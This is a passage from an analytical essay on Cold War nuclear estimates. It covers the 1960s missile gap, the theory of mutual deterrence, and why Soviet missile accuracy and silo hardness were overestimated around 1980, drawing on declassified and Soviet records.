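That was only half right. Finding nothing is weak evidence against a small force and fairly strong evidence against a large one, and it counts for more when more of the area has been searched. In 1961 the agencies assumed eight launchers to a missile complex, so 140 launchers would have made about 17 complexes. Suppose, for illustration, that photographs covered a tenth of the places where the complexes might be. If the complexes were located at random, the chance of missing all 17 would be 0.9<sup>17</sup>, or about one in six. If the photographs covered a quarter, it would be 0.75<sup>17</sup>,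 or less than one in a hundred. If there were only one complex, the chance of missing it would be 90 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

Analysts in 1960 did not know what a Soviet missile base looked like. The U-2 flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and work on bases due to open in mid-1961 might not have begun by then. But according to Parkinson and Potter, the analysts learned from American contractors that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find a workforce close to that size. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It could confirm only the test range and listed four more as possible.

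Army intelligence drew the right conclusion at the time. Its chief wrote in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that much of the evidence consisted of "negative indications" and that dismissing it led to unrealistic overestimates. At the other extreme, Kaplan describes Strategic Air Command intelligence officers who argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not refute.

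### The steady build-up that did not happen

The estimators also assumed that once the Soviets had a working missile, they would produce it in growing numbers. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the February 1960 range was what one factory could turn out, and the high end was what two could. The estimators took continued testing as a sign that large-scale deployment would follow.

They already had some reason to doubt this. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, and its supercold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. In August 1958 the agencies had noted the "serious logistical and operational problems" of missiles that large. Testing was also slow. A panel of missile experts that advised Dulles had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there were only 15. The panel concluded from this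 that the Soviets were proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, and the NIEs dropped the idea of a crash programme. But nobody asked whether the Soviets meant to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

By September 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller successor. Skipping a generation of a weapon in this way can look like concealment for years. The February 1960 forecast was 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961, 250 to 350 in mid-1962 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. The actual numbers were 4, 4, 38 and 91.

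### Who gained from high numbers

From 1960 on, Air Force intelligence consistently gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the other agencies did, and the Air Force stood to get more missiles and bombers if that force was large. Weapons companies had a similar interest. Kaplan describes how Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, went to see Dulles in the summer of 1958. Symington's informant, Thomas Lanphier, was an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and he claimed that CIA staff were hiding Soviet ICBM tests from their director. An inquiry found nothing to support the claim, and Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles as ICBM tests.

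Lanphier did notice an important discrepancy, however. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, and the CIA had counted six. He took this to mean that there had been more tests, an explanation that suited his employer. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff came to believe instead that the official forecast was wrong.

The Army and Navy's low estimate was the nearest to the truth, but other agencies discounted it, partly because these services had an interest in the result too. They competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet missile force suited them. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, since its head had refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

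Competition between the services goes a long way towards explaining why their estimates differed, but self-interest can't explain most of the error. In August 1960 the highest figure for mid-1961 was the Air Force's 200, and the lowest was the Army and Navy's 50. Even 50 was more than twelve times the real number. The CIA, which wasn't buying missiles, estimated 150, much closer to the Air Force's figure than to the real one.

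### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev encouraged high American estimates of the Soviet missile force. After Sputnik he said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. The CIA accepted the announcement as fact in papers that year. When his son asked at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power.

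It was reasonable to take Khrushchev seriously. In December 1957 the agencies noted that Soviet announcements of this kind generally rested on real achievements, and the claim to have tested an ICBM that August was true. Khrushchev could get away with lying about production because he had told the truth about testing and the Americans had no way to check production. A government should probably give very little weight to a rival's boast that no outsider can verify, even if the rival's earlier boasts were accurate.

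British intelligence worked from much the same raw material as American intelligence, yet its estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were closer to the truth. The American figures therefore didn't follow from the evidence alone, and analysts' assumptions explain part of the difference. But for most of the period the British did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind that threatened Europe, and analysts in both countries were slow to give up views they already held. So the British success with ICBMs doesn't show that they had a better method in general.

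### What changed in 1961

Three kinds of new information arrived within about a year. The most important came from Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in 1958. Its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. In December 1960 a second flight photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, in the north, and by the following summer analysts had found more complexes under construction.

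An accident and a spy helped analysts interpret the pictures. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at the test range and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Analysts worked out what had happened over the next few months, partly from unusual flights into the area, and tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were developing a second generation of ICBMs. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the Americans and British, told them that Khrushchev's missile force was a bluff. His word alone was not enough to change the estimates, and he also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

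The June 1961 NIE lowered the estimate only partway, to between 50 and 100 launchers. In a memorandum that summer, which the State Department later published, intelligence officials called this "probably too high" and explained that it was based on the belief that deployment was relatively steady. By September, satellites and other sources gave good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out to contain no missiles. The real sites looked much like the installations at the test range, so analysts now knew what to search for.

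The lower estimate that followed was accurate. In the text published by the State Department, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The actual number was 91, and the Air Force had forecast about 250. The agencies kept their figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles because the new evidence supported it. The Soviets had built a large force of these missiles, which could reach Europe and parts of Asia but not the United States.

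This result is evidence against the idea that American intelligence inflated everything. The same agencies, with the same interests and the same opinion of Khrushchev, had been about right on medium-range missiles, which the Soviets had tested hundreds of times within range of American radar. They also corrected their ICBM estimates within months of getting good photographs. The faults Thielmann describes were real, but they distorted estimates mostly where there was little evidence to correct them.

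### What Kennedy knew, and what the estimators were to blame for

Day refutes the popular story that Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap because nobody had told him the truth. Dulles briefed him for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, and Soviet missiles were one of the subjects. When Kennedy asked how the United States itself stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. Kennedy said he hoped to see Gates, the defense secretary.

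Kennedy may not have known that the gap was false. If Dulles used the estimate then in force, he would have described to him a Soviet force of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, while the American plan that Kaplan reports was for 65 missiles. That October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. This was a reasonable claim on the CIA's own figures, but it was much less reasonable to present it as certain, because the Army and Navy figure of 50 would have left the Soviets behind. Thielmann cites later studies that found Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. Kennedy may never have heard the lowest figure. Kaplan thinks that no senator knew how widely the agencies disagreed, though Dulles had told the Senate in January 1960 that the Air Force expected faster growth than the other agencies.

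In his paper for the CIA, Stoertz accepted that the NIEs had contributed to the missile gap crisis but denied that they had caused it. He blamed the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and the public habit of comparing estimates of the future Soviet force with American plans. He pointed out that the agencies had not made this comparison themselves and that their estimates were secret.

He had reasons to see it that way, since he had helped produce the estimates and the CIA wanted the paper for its director to use with the new administration. The incoming president, Richard Nixon, had lost to Kennedy in 1960. Still, part of the defence holds up. Sputnik and Khrushchev would have frightened Americans without any NIE, and the Gaither report gave its warning a month before the agencies produced their most alarming schedule.

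But secrecy is a weak excuse, because defense secretaries and the CIA director gave the figures to Congress, and Stoertz himself conceded that both defenders and critics of the administration used the estimates' conclusions in public. Secrecy may even have made things worse. The figures became public without their footnotes, so people heard that the Soviets might have 500 missiles but not that the estimators had picked that number arbitrarily.

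## The case that a lead would have changed little: mutual deterrence

The missile gap did not exist, but even if the Soviet Union had had several hundred ICBMs in 1961, or the power to destroy every American silo in 1980, it could arguably have done very little with that advantage. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the best-known argument for this view. Talk of the missile gap had drawn him to nuclear strategy as a student, and he returned to the subject in the late 1970s, when he was doing work for the CIA and found the official analyses superficial.

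### Jervis's argument

In 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces would from then on exist mainly to avert wars rather than to win them. Jervis built on this idea, and scholars call the developed version the theory of the nuclear revolution. The theory applies only under mutual deterrence, so it does not automatically apply to a lead in AI.

Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that a country wins a war if fighting leaves it better off than making the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France won the Second World War by this test, despite their losses, because a Nazi victory would have been worse. Both sides would fail the test in an all-out nuclear war. American officials often looked instead at which side would be better off afterward. Harold Brown, as secretary of the Air Force in 1968, worried that the Soviets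 might not be deterred if they expected to recover several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 called for forces that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than its enemy. Jervis objected that such comparisons between two ruined countries leave out whether the war's aims were worth the ruin.

Extra weapons also can't protect the attacker's own cities. Charles Glaser, another defender of the theory, makes this argument in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. A country has tens to a few hundred targets whose loss would bring down its society, and each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If there are 200 such targets, an attacker who destroys 98 percent of the enemy's warheads still leaves one for each. More missiles might raise the share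 destroyed from 80 to 90 percent, an impressive military result, but the attacker's cities would be no safer. The defender can also add warheads or make them harder to find.

A threat to start an all-out war over Berlin is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a crisis can get out of control without anyone choosing that. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and said there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. On this view, the side less willing to risk disaster gives way. Jervis thought the defender usually has the advantage, because it tends to care more about what it already holds and the challenger has to make the first move.

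An example with invented numbers shows how little a lead need matter in such a contest. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units by giving up West Berlin, the Soviet Union would lose 6 by dropping its demands, and each would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. The Americans should then accept a risk of war of up to about 1 percent and the Soviets only 0.6 percent, so the Soviets should yield first. A missile lead that cut Soviet losses in a war to 900 would raise their limit to 0.67 percent, and they should still yield first. To reverse the outcome, the lead would have to cut Soviet losses by more than 40 percent. Under mutual deterrence it can't cut them by nearly that much, because the surviving American warheads would still reach nearly everything that mattered.

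Jervis predicted from this that the superpowers would stay at peace and have few crises, and that the results of those crises would not closely follow the nuclear balance. He accepted that war could still come by accident, or because a government thought that not fighting would be even worse.

### The 1970s with the silos gone

The theory fits the second scare better than the first. In 1960 much of the American force consisted of bombers on open airfields, and Wohlstetter had good reason to doubt that enough of them would survive, although the intelligence agencies thought the United States could still retaliate. By the late 1970s much of the force was in submarines that the Soviets could not find.

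In the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1980, which Podvig quotes, US intelligence agencies judged that the submarines and bombers could destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value" without the ICBMs. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that US retaliation would destroy 70 to 80 percent of the Soviet economy, in a study reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The study assumed that a Soviet first strike had destroyed most of the ICBMs and that the United States retaliated mainly with bombers and with submarine missiles carrying up to ten 40-kiloton warheads each.

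The same study bears on Nitze's claim that American retaliation might kill only about 12 million people. The government studies that the Office drew on estimated 50 to 100 million dead if the Soviet population stayed in place. If the Soviets evacuated their cities first, one agency estimated 23 to 34 million dead, two to three times Nitze's figure. The agency had crude data on the Soviet Union, and people disagreed about whether the evacuation it assumed was realistic. But the attack plan did not aim to kill people, and it would probably have spared concentrations of evacuees. The estimate is therefore already based on much of what Nitze assumed, and it is still in the same range as the Soviet death toll in the Second World War. An evacuation would also leave the steelworks and refineries in place.

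Nitze could accept all of this and still say that a president might not dare to retaliate. Jervis answered that Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country on that restraint, and on every American officer acting and every communication link working as they hoped after nuclear explosions across the Great Plains. Soviet planners don't seem to have been tempted to try. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Former officials have a motive to describe themselves as cautious, but this account at least cites a specific study from the time.

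### Why the Scowcroft Commission judged the forces together

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces, known as the Scowcroft Commission, reached part of the same conclusion in 1983 without adopting Jervis's theory. It gave three reasons for assessing missiles, bombers and submarines together.

Each kind of weapon insures against the failure of the others. If the United States relied on submarines alone, the Soviets could put all their research into finding submarines, and one breakthrough would be enough. The different kinds also protect one another because any attacker would face a timing problem. The commission added that if the United States launched its ICBMs in the interval after the bomber bases had been hit, it would be responding to nuclear explosions on American soil, not to a radar warning that might be false. Each kind can also do something the others can't. Submarines can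 hide for months and hold their missiles in reserve, bombers can take off on a warning and turn back, and ICBMs can hit a particular military target quickly and under close control.

A weapon could therefore add a great deal to deterrence even if its own survival depended on the rest of the force. The commission judged that silo vulnerability was not a big enough part of the problem to justify packing new silos close together or building missile defences around them. It could think of only one kind of attack in which MX missiles in the old silos would be of no use, in which thousands of warheads fell on the missile fields with no early explosions at the bomber bases. The commission was content to rely on the submarines and bombers, and on the many things that could go wrong for the attacker, against such an attack, so long as work had begun on a more survivable missile for the long run.

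Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs*, published that July, questioned whether this was good enough. It argued that bombers and silos would protect each other only until the Soviets had missiles accurate enough to threaten both at once, and that submarines could be relied on only until someone learned to find them. The commission had partly conceded the point. It expected submarine missiles to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s and doubted that silos would stay reasonably safe beyond the end of the century. Its verdict therefore applied to the 1980s, when the window was supposed to be open.

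But the commission still wanted 100 MX missiles. It granted that a nuclear imbalance would matter little if it could be isolated from the rest of world politics, unless it was massive enough to tempt an attack. The commission didn't think it could be isolated, because Soviet leaders judged their chances by military trends and would press harder if the trends favoured them. It also argued that cancelling the MX would suggest a lack of will, after four presidents had called the missile important and the government had spent over $5 billion on it. Jervis thought this a confused reason for buying a missile. It is certainly an awkward one, because it would justify finishing almost any weapon already under construction.

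### Does superiority win crises?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who favours a larger American arsenal, has challenged Jervis on the evidence. In a 2013 article, "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve", he accepted that crises are contests in running risks, but argued that the side with more weapons would suffer less in a war, so it can run more risk and should win more often. In the invented example above, Kroenig would expect the lead to reduce the losses enough to matter.

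He tested this on 52 observations, each recording how one nuclear-armed state fared against another in a crisis. The state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way, even after he allowed for differences in conventional forces. If the result is sound, a real Soviet lead would have been worth worrying about even with American submarines safe at sea.

Jervis objected in Gavin's roundtable that Kroenig's measures of the nuclear balance are too crude, and that some of the confrontations were too far from nuclear war to bear on the question. The first objection is more damaging because Kroenig's mechanism depends on how much each side would suffer, which a comparison of arsenals doesn't measure. Doubling an arsenal from 5,000 to 10,000 warheads may barely change the number of people who would die. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, places Kroenig's article among studies that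 rely on gross measures such as the size of forces and do not examine how much damage governments expected to suffer in a nuclear exchange.

The 52 observations also come from a much smaller number of crises, so the results depend heavily on how a few cases are coded. Cuba in 1962, for example, looks like a victory for the side with far more weapons, but Jervis saw it as closer to a compromise, since Kennedy would rather make some concession than use force or let the crisis run on.

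In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", published in the same journal in 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They mainly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't, so the study doesn't directly test Kroenig's claim. But a nuclear state facing a non-nuclear one has the largest superiority possible, and if that doesn't help, it is hard to see why a lead of 1,400 missiles to 1,050 would. Kroenig could reply that nuclear states may make harder demands, which would hide an advantage. Neither dataset can rule that out, and neither contains the kind of case Nitze feared, in which the Soviets had a clear lead and tried to use it.

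Another objection is that if nuclear forces cancel out, the Soviets might feel free to advance by smaller means. Some observers explained Soviet moves in Africa this way. Jervis answered that the forces never cancel out completely, because a small war always carries some chance of becoming a large one. His answer is probably too reassuring about places like Angola, where neither superpower would have risked much. But the objection applies equally to an even balance, so more American missiles would not have addressed it.

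### Soviet leaders who doubted their own deterrent

Soviet records and declassified American ones pose a more serious problem for Jervis. Brendan Green and Austin Long have used them to argue that Soviet leaders around 1980 were not sure they could retaliate, and Long sets out the evidence in Gavin's roundtable. The Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, yet a secret American review, declassified in 2015, described its force as highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet Defence Ministry wrote that the land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 150 by 2000, but planners thought they needed to hit 200.

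The weakness had several causes. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Americans had become good at tracking them. Soviet warning systems were poor. According to Podvig, about 40 percent of the silos in 1979 could withstand no more than 150 psi. He estimates that some 300 ICBMs would have survived an American first strike that year, and fewer in later years as American missiles improved. When Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Soviet officers worried about who had the authority to order retaliation. The Soviets later deployed a partly automatic system, Perimetr, which could release the missiles without a further order once the leaders had switched it on.

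Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, doubted that his country could match the quality of American weapons within a generation or two. He said that modern arms depended on computers, and that American children played with computers while parts of his own ministry had none. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, feared that Washington might be preparing a surprise attack and had the KGB watch for signs of one.

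Some stories about Soviet fear are doubtful. One is that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, nearly provoked a Soviet attack. Miles treats this as a myth in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, and Long agrees that writers have probably overstated it. The evidence about retaliation doesn't depend on that episode.

Jervis had assumed that any country with missiles, bombers and submarines could easily keep a secure force, but he now accepted that this was not true of the Soviet Union. He also conceded that he had underrated how much American leaders hoped to escape mutual deterrence. But he held to his main claim, because leaders on both sides still treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster. The Soviet figures give him some support. If 200 of the surviving ICBMs in 1979 carried MIRVs, as Podvig estimates, they had at least 800 warheads. Hitting 80 targets would also have been a failure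 only by the planners' own standard. An American president would hardly have thought a war worth fighting because the United States would lose 80 targets rather than 200.

Glaser makes the same point in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a symposium on Green's book. He argues that the Soviets probably never lost the ability to retaliate, because their silos were still fairly safe when their submarines were most exposed. Green himself found that mutual deterrence lasted to the end of the Cold War, but he claims it was delicate, so each side had to keep working to preserve it and could gain by making the other unsure.

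For the window of vulnerability, this research shows that the United States held the lead and that such a lead can be worth having. The American advantage lay in accuracy, sensors and submarine tracking, which counts of missiles or throw weight don't measure. Green rated the American submarines as highly survivable. While Nitze was warning that the larger Soviet ICBM force would make an American president back down, the Soviets were worrying that this force might not be able to strike back.

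### When leaders believe in numbers

Both governments spent heavily on larger arsenals, which is hard to explain if numbers matter so little. Milne finds that neither superpower ever accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent, and that both kept trying to escape it. Even arms control served this purpose. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the language of "strategic stability" in the arms reduction talks of the 1980s to tip the balance in its own favour.

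Jervis came to think that professors and presidents see superiority differently partly because of their responsibilities. A professor can call it meaningless, but a president has to imagine the day when deterrence fails, and will want whatever might save some of the country. Henry Kissinger changed his view more than once. In 1969 he suspected that the damage the Soviets could do would affect a president's resolve. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts that he dismissed superiority as meaningless in 1974, just after arms talks in Moscow, but by 1979 said that American superiority had been valuable and that Soviet superiority was cause for concern.

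Beliefs like these can make a lead matter more than the theory implies. If Soviet leaders thought that more missiles entitled them to push harder, and Americans thought so too, a Soviet lead might have won concessions even though it would have been useless in a war. The commission made this argument for the MX. Jervis saw that such reasoning reinforces itself, since each side buys weapons because the other might be impressed by them, and the purchases confirm that weapons are impressive. The same reasoning suggests a remedy cheaper than new missiles. Americans who announced that their country was falling behind were telling Moscow that the numbers counted. An administration worried about Soviet perceptions could have begun by saying, truthfully, that its submarines were safe.

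James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the mid-1970s, argued that if the balance was so robust that a Soviet lead didn't matter, new American weapons couldn't upset it either, so the critics had no reason to object to them. Jervis admitted that his book had not fully dealt with this argument. Part of the answer is that useless weapons still cost money. The rest is that weapons built to destroy the other side's missiles could lead leaders to believe that a nuclear war would stay under control, or could frighten an opponent who already doubted its ability to retaliate. After Green and Long's work, the danger of frightening such an opponent looks more real than it did when Jervis wrote.

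Leaders' budgets followed the number of weapons on each side much more closely than their conduct in crises did. Fiona Cunningham, writing in Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, notes that Green does not dispute Jervis's claim about how crises end. She adds that the records he studied contain no explanation of how American leaders expected a partial advantage to make the Soviets back down while Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. Green expects nuclear weapons to restrain leaders less the further a decision is from using one. That would explain how the same president could pay for a counterforce build-up and then look for a compromise in a crisis.

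China is the best evidence that a government can decline to compete. Cunningham points out that for decades its leaders kept a small force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the American or Soviet arsenals. That policy may be changing. Robinson (2024), in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, reports that China has nearly 500 warheads, is on course to triple that number by 2035, and has built three new fields of missile silos. He warns against responding with another build-up, as Kennedy did after finding that the missile gap was false. The Chinese expansion could mean that Beijing now believes the size of its arsenal matters, or that it fears American weapons could now destroy a small force before it was used. If the reason is fear, a larger American counterforce arsenal would be a poor response because it would give China more reason to build.

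## Could Soviet missiles have destroyed the American silos?

The argument from mutual deterrence holds even if every American silo was vulnerable. But the window of vulnerability also rested on the claim that Soviet missiles could destroy most of the silos, which can now be checked against Soviet records. In 1981, US intelligence agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet attack, with two warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo, would destroy about 75 to 80 percent of them, and that by the mid-1980s it would destroy about 90 percent. Whether they were right depended mostly on how close a Soviet warhead would land to a silo after flying 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres.

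### The arithmetic of a silo attack

Every warhead has a lethal radius against a silo of a given hardness, the distance within which its explosion destroys the silo. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, give a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres for a half-megaton warhead and a 2,000-psi silo. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Science and society test VIII*, a teaching paper from the early 1980s, uses a formula that makes it possible to check this figure. It comes from nuclear tests at the Earth's surface:

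P = 14.7 (Y/r³) + 12.8 √(Y/r³)

Here P is the blast pressure in psi, Y the yield in megatons and r the distance in nautical miles. For half a megaton and 2,000 psi, r is 0.158 nautical miles, or 293 metres.

The chance of landing inside that circle depends on the missile's CEP. If misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-curve pattern, then

kill probability = 1 − 0.5<sup>(lethal radius ÷ CEP)²</sup>

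When the CEP equals the lethal radius, a warhead by definition has a 50 percent chance of landing close enough to destroy the silo. The chance rises to 94 percent if the CEP is half the lethal radius and falls to 16 percent if it is twice the lethal radius.

American estimates from around 1980 gave the best Soviet missiles a CEP centred on about 250 metres, meaning that half their warheads would land within that distance of the target. Soviet records suggest the CEP was about 385 metres. With a lethal radius of 300 metres, a warhead would have a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo at the American estimate and a 34 percent chance at the Soviet figure.

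A second warhead can destroy a silo that survived the first. If the two don't affect each other, a silo's chance of surviving both is the square of its chance of surviving one. Some missiles fail in flight, so each warhead's kill probability must first be multiplied by its missile's reliability.

| Attack on a 2,000-psi silo with half-megaton warheads | CEP 250 m (American estimate) | CEP 385 m (Soviet records) |
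|---|---|---|
| One warhead, perfectly reliable | 63% | 34% |
| Two warheads, perfectly reliable | 86% | 57% |
| Two warheads, 85 percent reliable | 79% | 50% |
| Two warheads, 75 percent reliable | 72% | 45% |

If Soviet missiles were 85 percent reliable, an attack would have left about 215 of 1,000 American silos standing using the American figure for the missiles' accuracy, and about 500 using the Soviet figure. The two accuracy figures differ by 135 metres, or roughly one part in 60,000 of the distance flown.

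Accuracy matters more than explosive power because blast pressure near an explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance. A warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only an eighth of the explosive power to destroy it. In Hafemeister's example of an SS-18 warhead attacking a Minuteman silo, cutting the typical miss distance (the CEP) by 10 percent raised the chance of success by about 11 percent, while adding 10 percent to the yield raised it by about 4 percent. American intelligence counted Soviet missiles correctly, but an error in estimating their accuracy could still make it badly wrong about what they could destroy.

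### What the Soviet records show

The Soviet figures come mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. His papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, contain notes he took at the time and copies of official documents. Podvig used them for his 2008 study, along with his own interviews and official histories by Soviet missile designers.

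| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, from 1974 | 470 m, then about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions of the same missiles, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

In the mid-1970s the agencies agreed that the first MIRVed missiles had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They expected the next generation to reach 280 metres in the early 1980s, so they saw no serious threat to the silos before the middle or late 1980s. In 1976 the outside experts on missile accuracy, whom Podvig counts as part of Team B, challenged these estimates. The agencies resisted at first, but later NIEs generally used a CEP of about 400 metres.

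Von Hippel holds that Team B leaned towards the worst case and skewed the CIA's later estimates in the same direction. Team B certainly pushed them further from the truth. Critics accused the CIA of complacency, but its original figure of 470 metres already credited the Soviets with much better accuracy than they had. The revision to 400 metres was small, however. With half-megaton warheads and 85 percent reliability, it raises the share of silos destroyed by two warheads each from 37 to 47 percent.

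American analysts made a larger error after the Soviets began testing improved versions of all three missiles in October 1977. These had better guidance but almost the same rocket bodies. The analysts apparently mistook them for the next generation, arriving several years early, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. In Soviet tests, the improved SS-17 had a CEP of about 400 metres, and the other two missiles performed similarly. Team B may have made analysts more willing to believe in a leap in accuracy, but the record doesn't show how much, and the agencies already expected one before the panel met.

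American intelligence later found part of the mistake without Soviet documents. According to a history that Podvig cites, analysts changed their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy in 1985 from about 220 to 390 metres (0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles). The new figure is in the middle of the range in Kataev's papers, which is good evidence that the papers are right.

Podvig calculated how many Minuteman silos the Soviets could have destroyed in each year. He found that in 1991 they barely reached the capability that US intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier. They decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983, and deployed them in 1988. His deployment figures suggest that these missiles came too late because so few were in place by 1990. The Soviets then had 58 of the new SS-18s and 56 of the new SS-24s in silos. At ten warheads each, they carried 1,140 warheads,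 hardly more than one for each American silo.

Podvig's model is simple, but most of its assumptions favour the attacker. He assumed that Minuteman silos could withstand only 1,500 psi, that 85 percent of Soviet missiles would work, and that no warhead would disable another. He grants that simple models tend to understate what an attacker can do. But when he put the NIEs' figures for accuracy and yield into his model, it reproduced their results, so the disagreement comes from the figures, not the method.

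Podvig's evidence has limits. Most of the data on accuracy, hardness and deployment come from one document in one collection. Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which Podvig had to divide by 2.3 to get CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, well short of the distance to the American silos. Misses would normally have been larger over the longer distance, which strengthens the case against the window of vulnerability.

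The records don't show that the silos were safe, either. Losing half of them would still have meant losing about 500 missiles, and Soviet accuracy was improving. Bunn and Tsipis argued in 1983 that the threat was greatly exaggerated, but they also calculated that halving the CEP would let a two-warhead attack destroy more than 80 percent of the silos even if much went wrong. A later review of the calculations, *ICBM vulnerability*, concluded that American ICBMs might still be survivable when it appeared but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. Those who warned of the window were right about where the technology was heading but wrong about the date by roughly ten years. The date was central to their case because they wanted urgent action to get through the early 1980s.

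### How hard were the Soviet silos?

Nitze's scenario also required the Soviet Union to keep a large force of ICBMs that the United States could not destroy in return. In 1978 the US agencies projected what would happen if each side attacked the other's silos in 1988 with two warheads per silo. They expected about 670 of the 1,250 Soviet silos to survive, but no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American ones.

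This comparison depended on Soviet silo hardness as well as on accuracy. American estimates of hardness were 5,000 psi, and in some cases 15,000 to 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and in 1979 only 334 of 1,398 were that strong. Another 284 could withstand 900 psi, and 200 could withstand 450. Most of the remaining 580, about 40 percent of the total, could withstand only 30. By 1985 the number of 1,500-psi silos had risen to 424. The Soviets planned to strengthen all the others to that level in the 1990s but apparently never did.

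By the same formulas, a silo's chance of survival depends heavily on its hardness. Bunn and Tsipis give the improved Minuteman III warhead a yield of 335 kilotons and a CEP of 0.1 nautical miles. One such warhead, if it worked, would have about a 29 percent chance of destroying a 15,000-psi silo, a 51 percent chance against a 5,000-psi silo, and an 80 percent chance against a 1,500-psi silo. It would be close to certain to destroy a 150-psi silo. So the estimates produced an alarming picture of what each side would have left by exaggerating both what Soviet missiles could destroy and how many of those missiles would survive an American attack.

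### Obstacles that testing could not remove

Wohlstetter had warned that an attacker would know things about his own weapons that the defender could only guess. He was right about accuracy, although what Soviet planners knew about the accuracy of their own missiles was discouraging. But an attack on 1,000 silos would also have depended on several things that neither side could test.

Soviet warheads might have disabled each other, a problem specialists call fratricide. If two arrived at a silo together, radiation from the first explosion would destroy the second warhead. If the second came a few seconds later, it would fly into a fireball, violent winds and debris from the ground. A warhead re-enters at about six kilometres per second, so hitting a particle of a few grams would probably destroy it. Large particles could take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground. The dust would stay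 in the air longer and wear away the warhead's nose unevenly, which would spoil its aim.

The attacker could wait for the air to clear, but that would give the defender time to respond. Bunn and Tsipis started from an attack that would destroy 72 percent of the silos, assuming a 250-metre CEP and 75 percent reliability. They then assumed that the second wave arrived ten minutes after the first, that debris destroyed only 5 percent of it, and that the disturbed air doubled the part of the error arising during re-entry. These changes reduced the share of silos destroyed to 65 percent. But a quarter of the first-wave warheads would have failed, leaving their target silos undamaged, and missiles rising slowly through the dust would be in much less danger than warheads diving into it. If the Americans launched the missiles from those silos between the waves, the attack would destroy only 56 percent.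 The attacker might try to prevent this by exploding more warheads above the silo fields at regular intervals, but that would use up more of its force.

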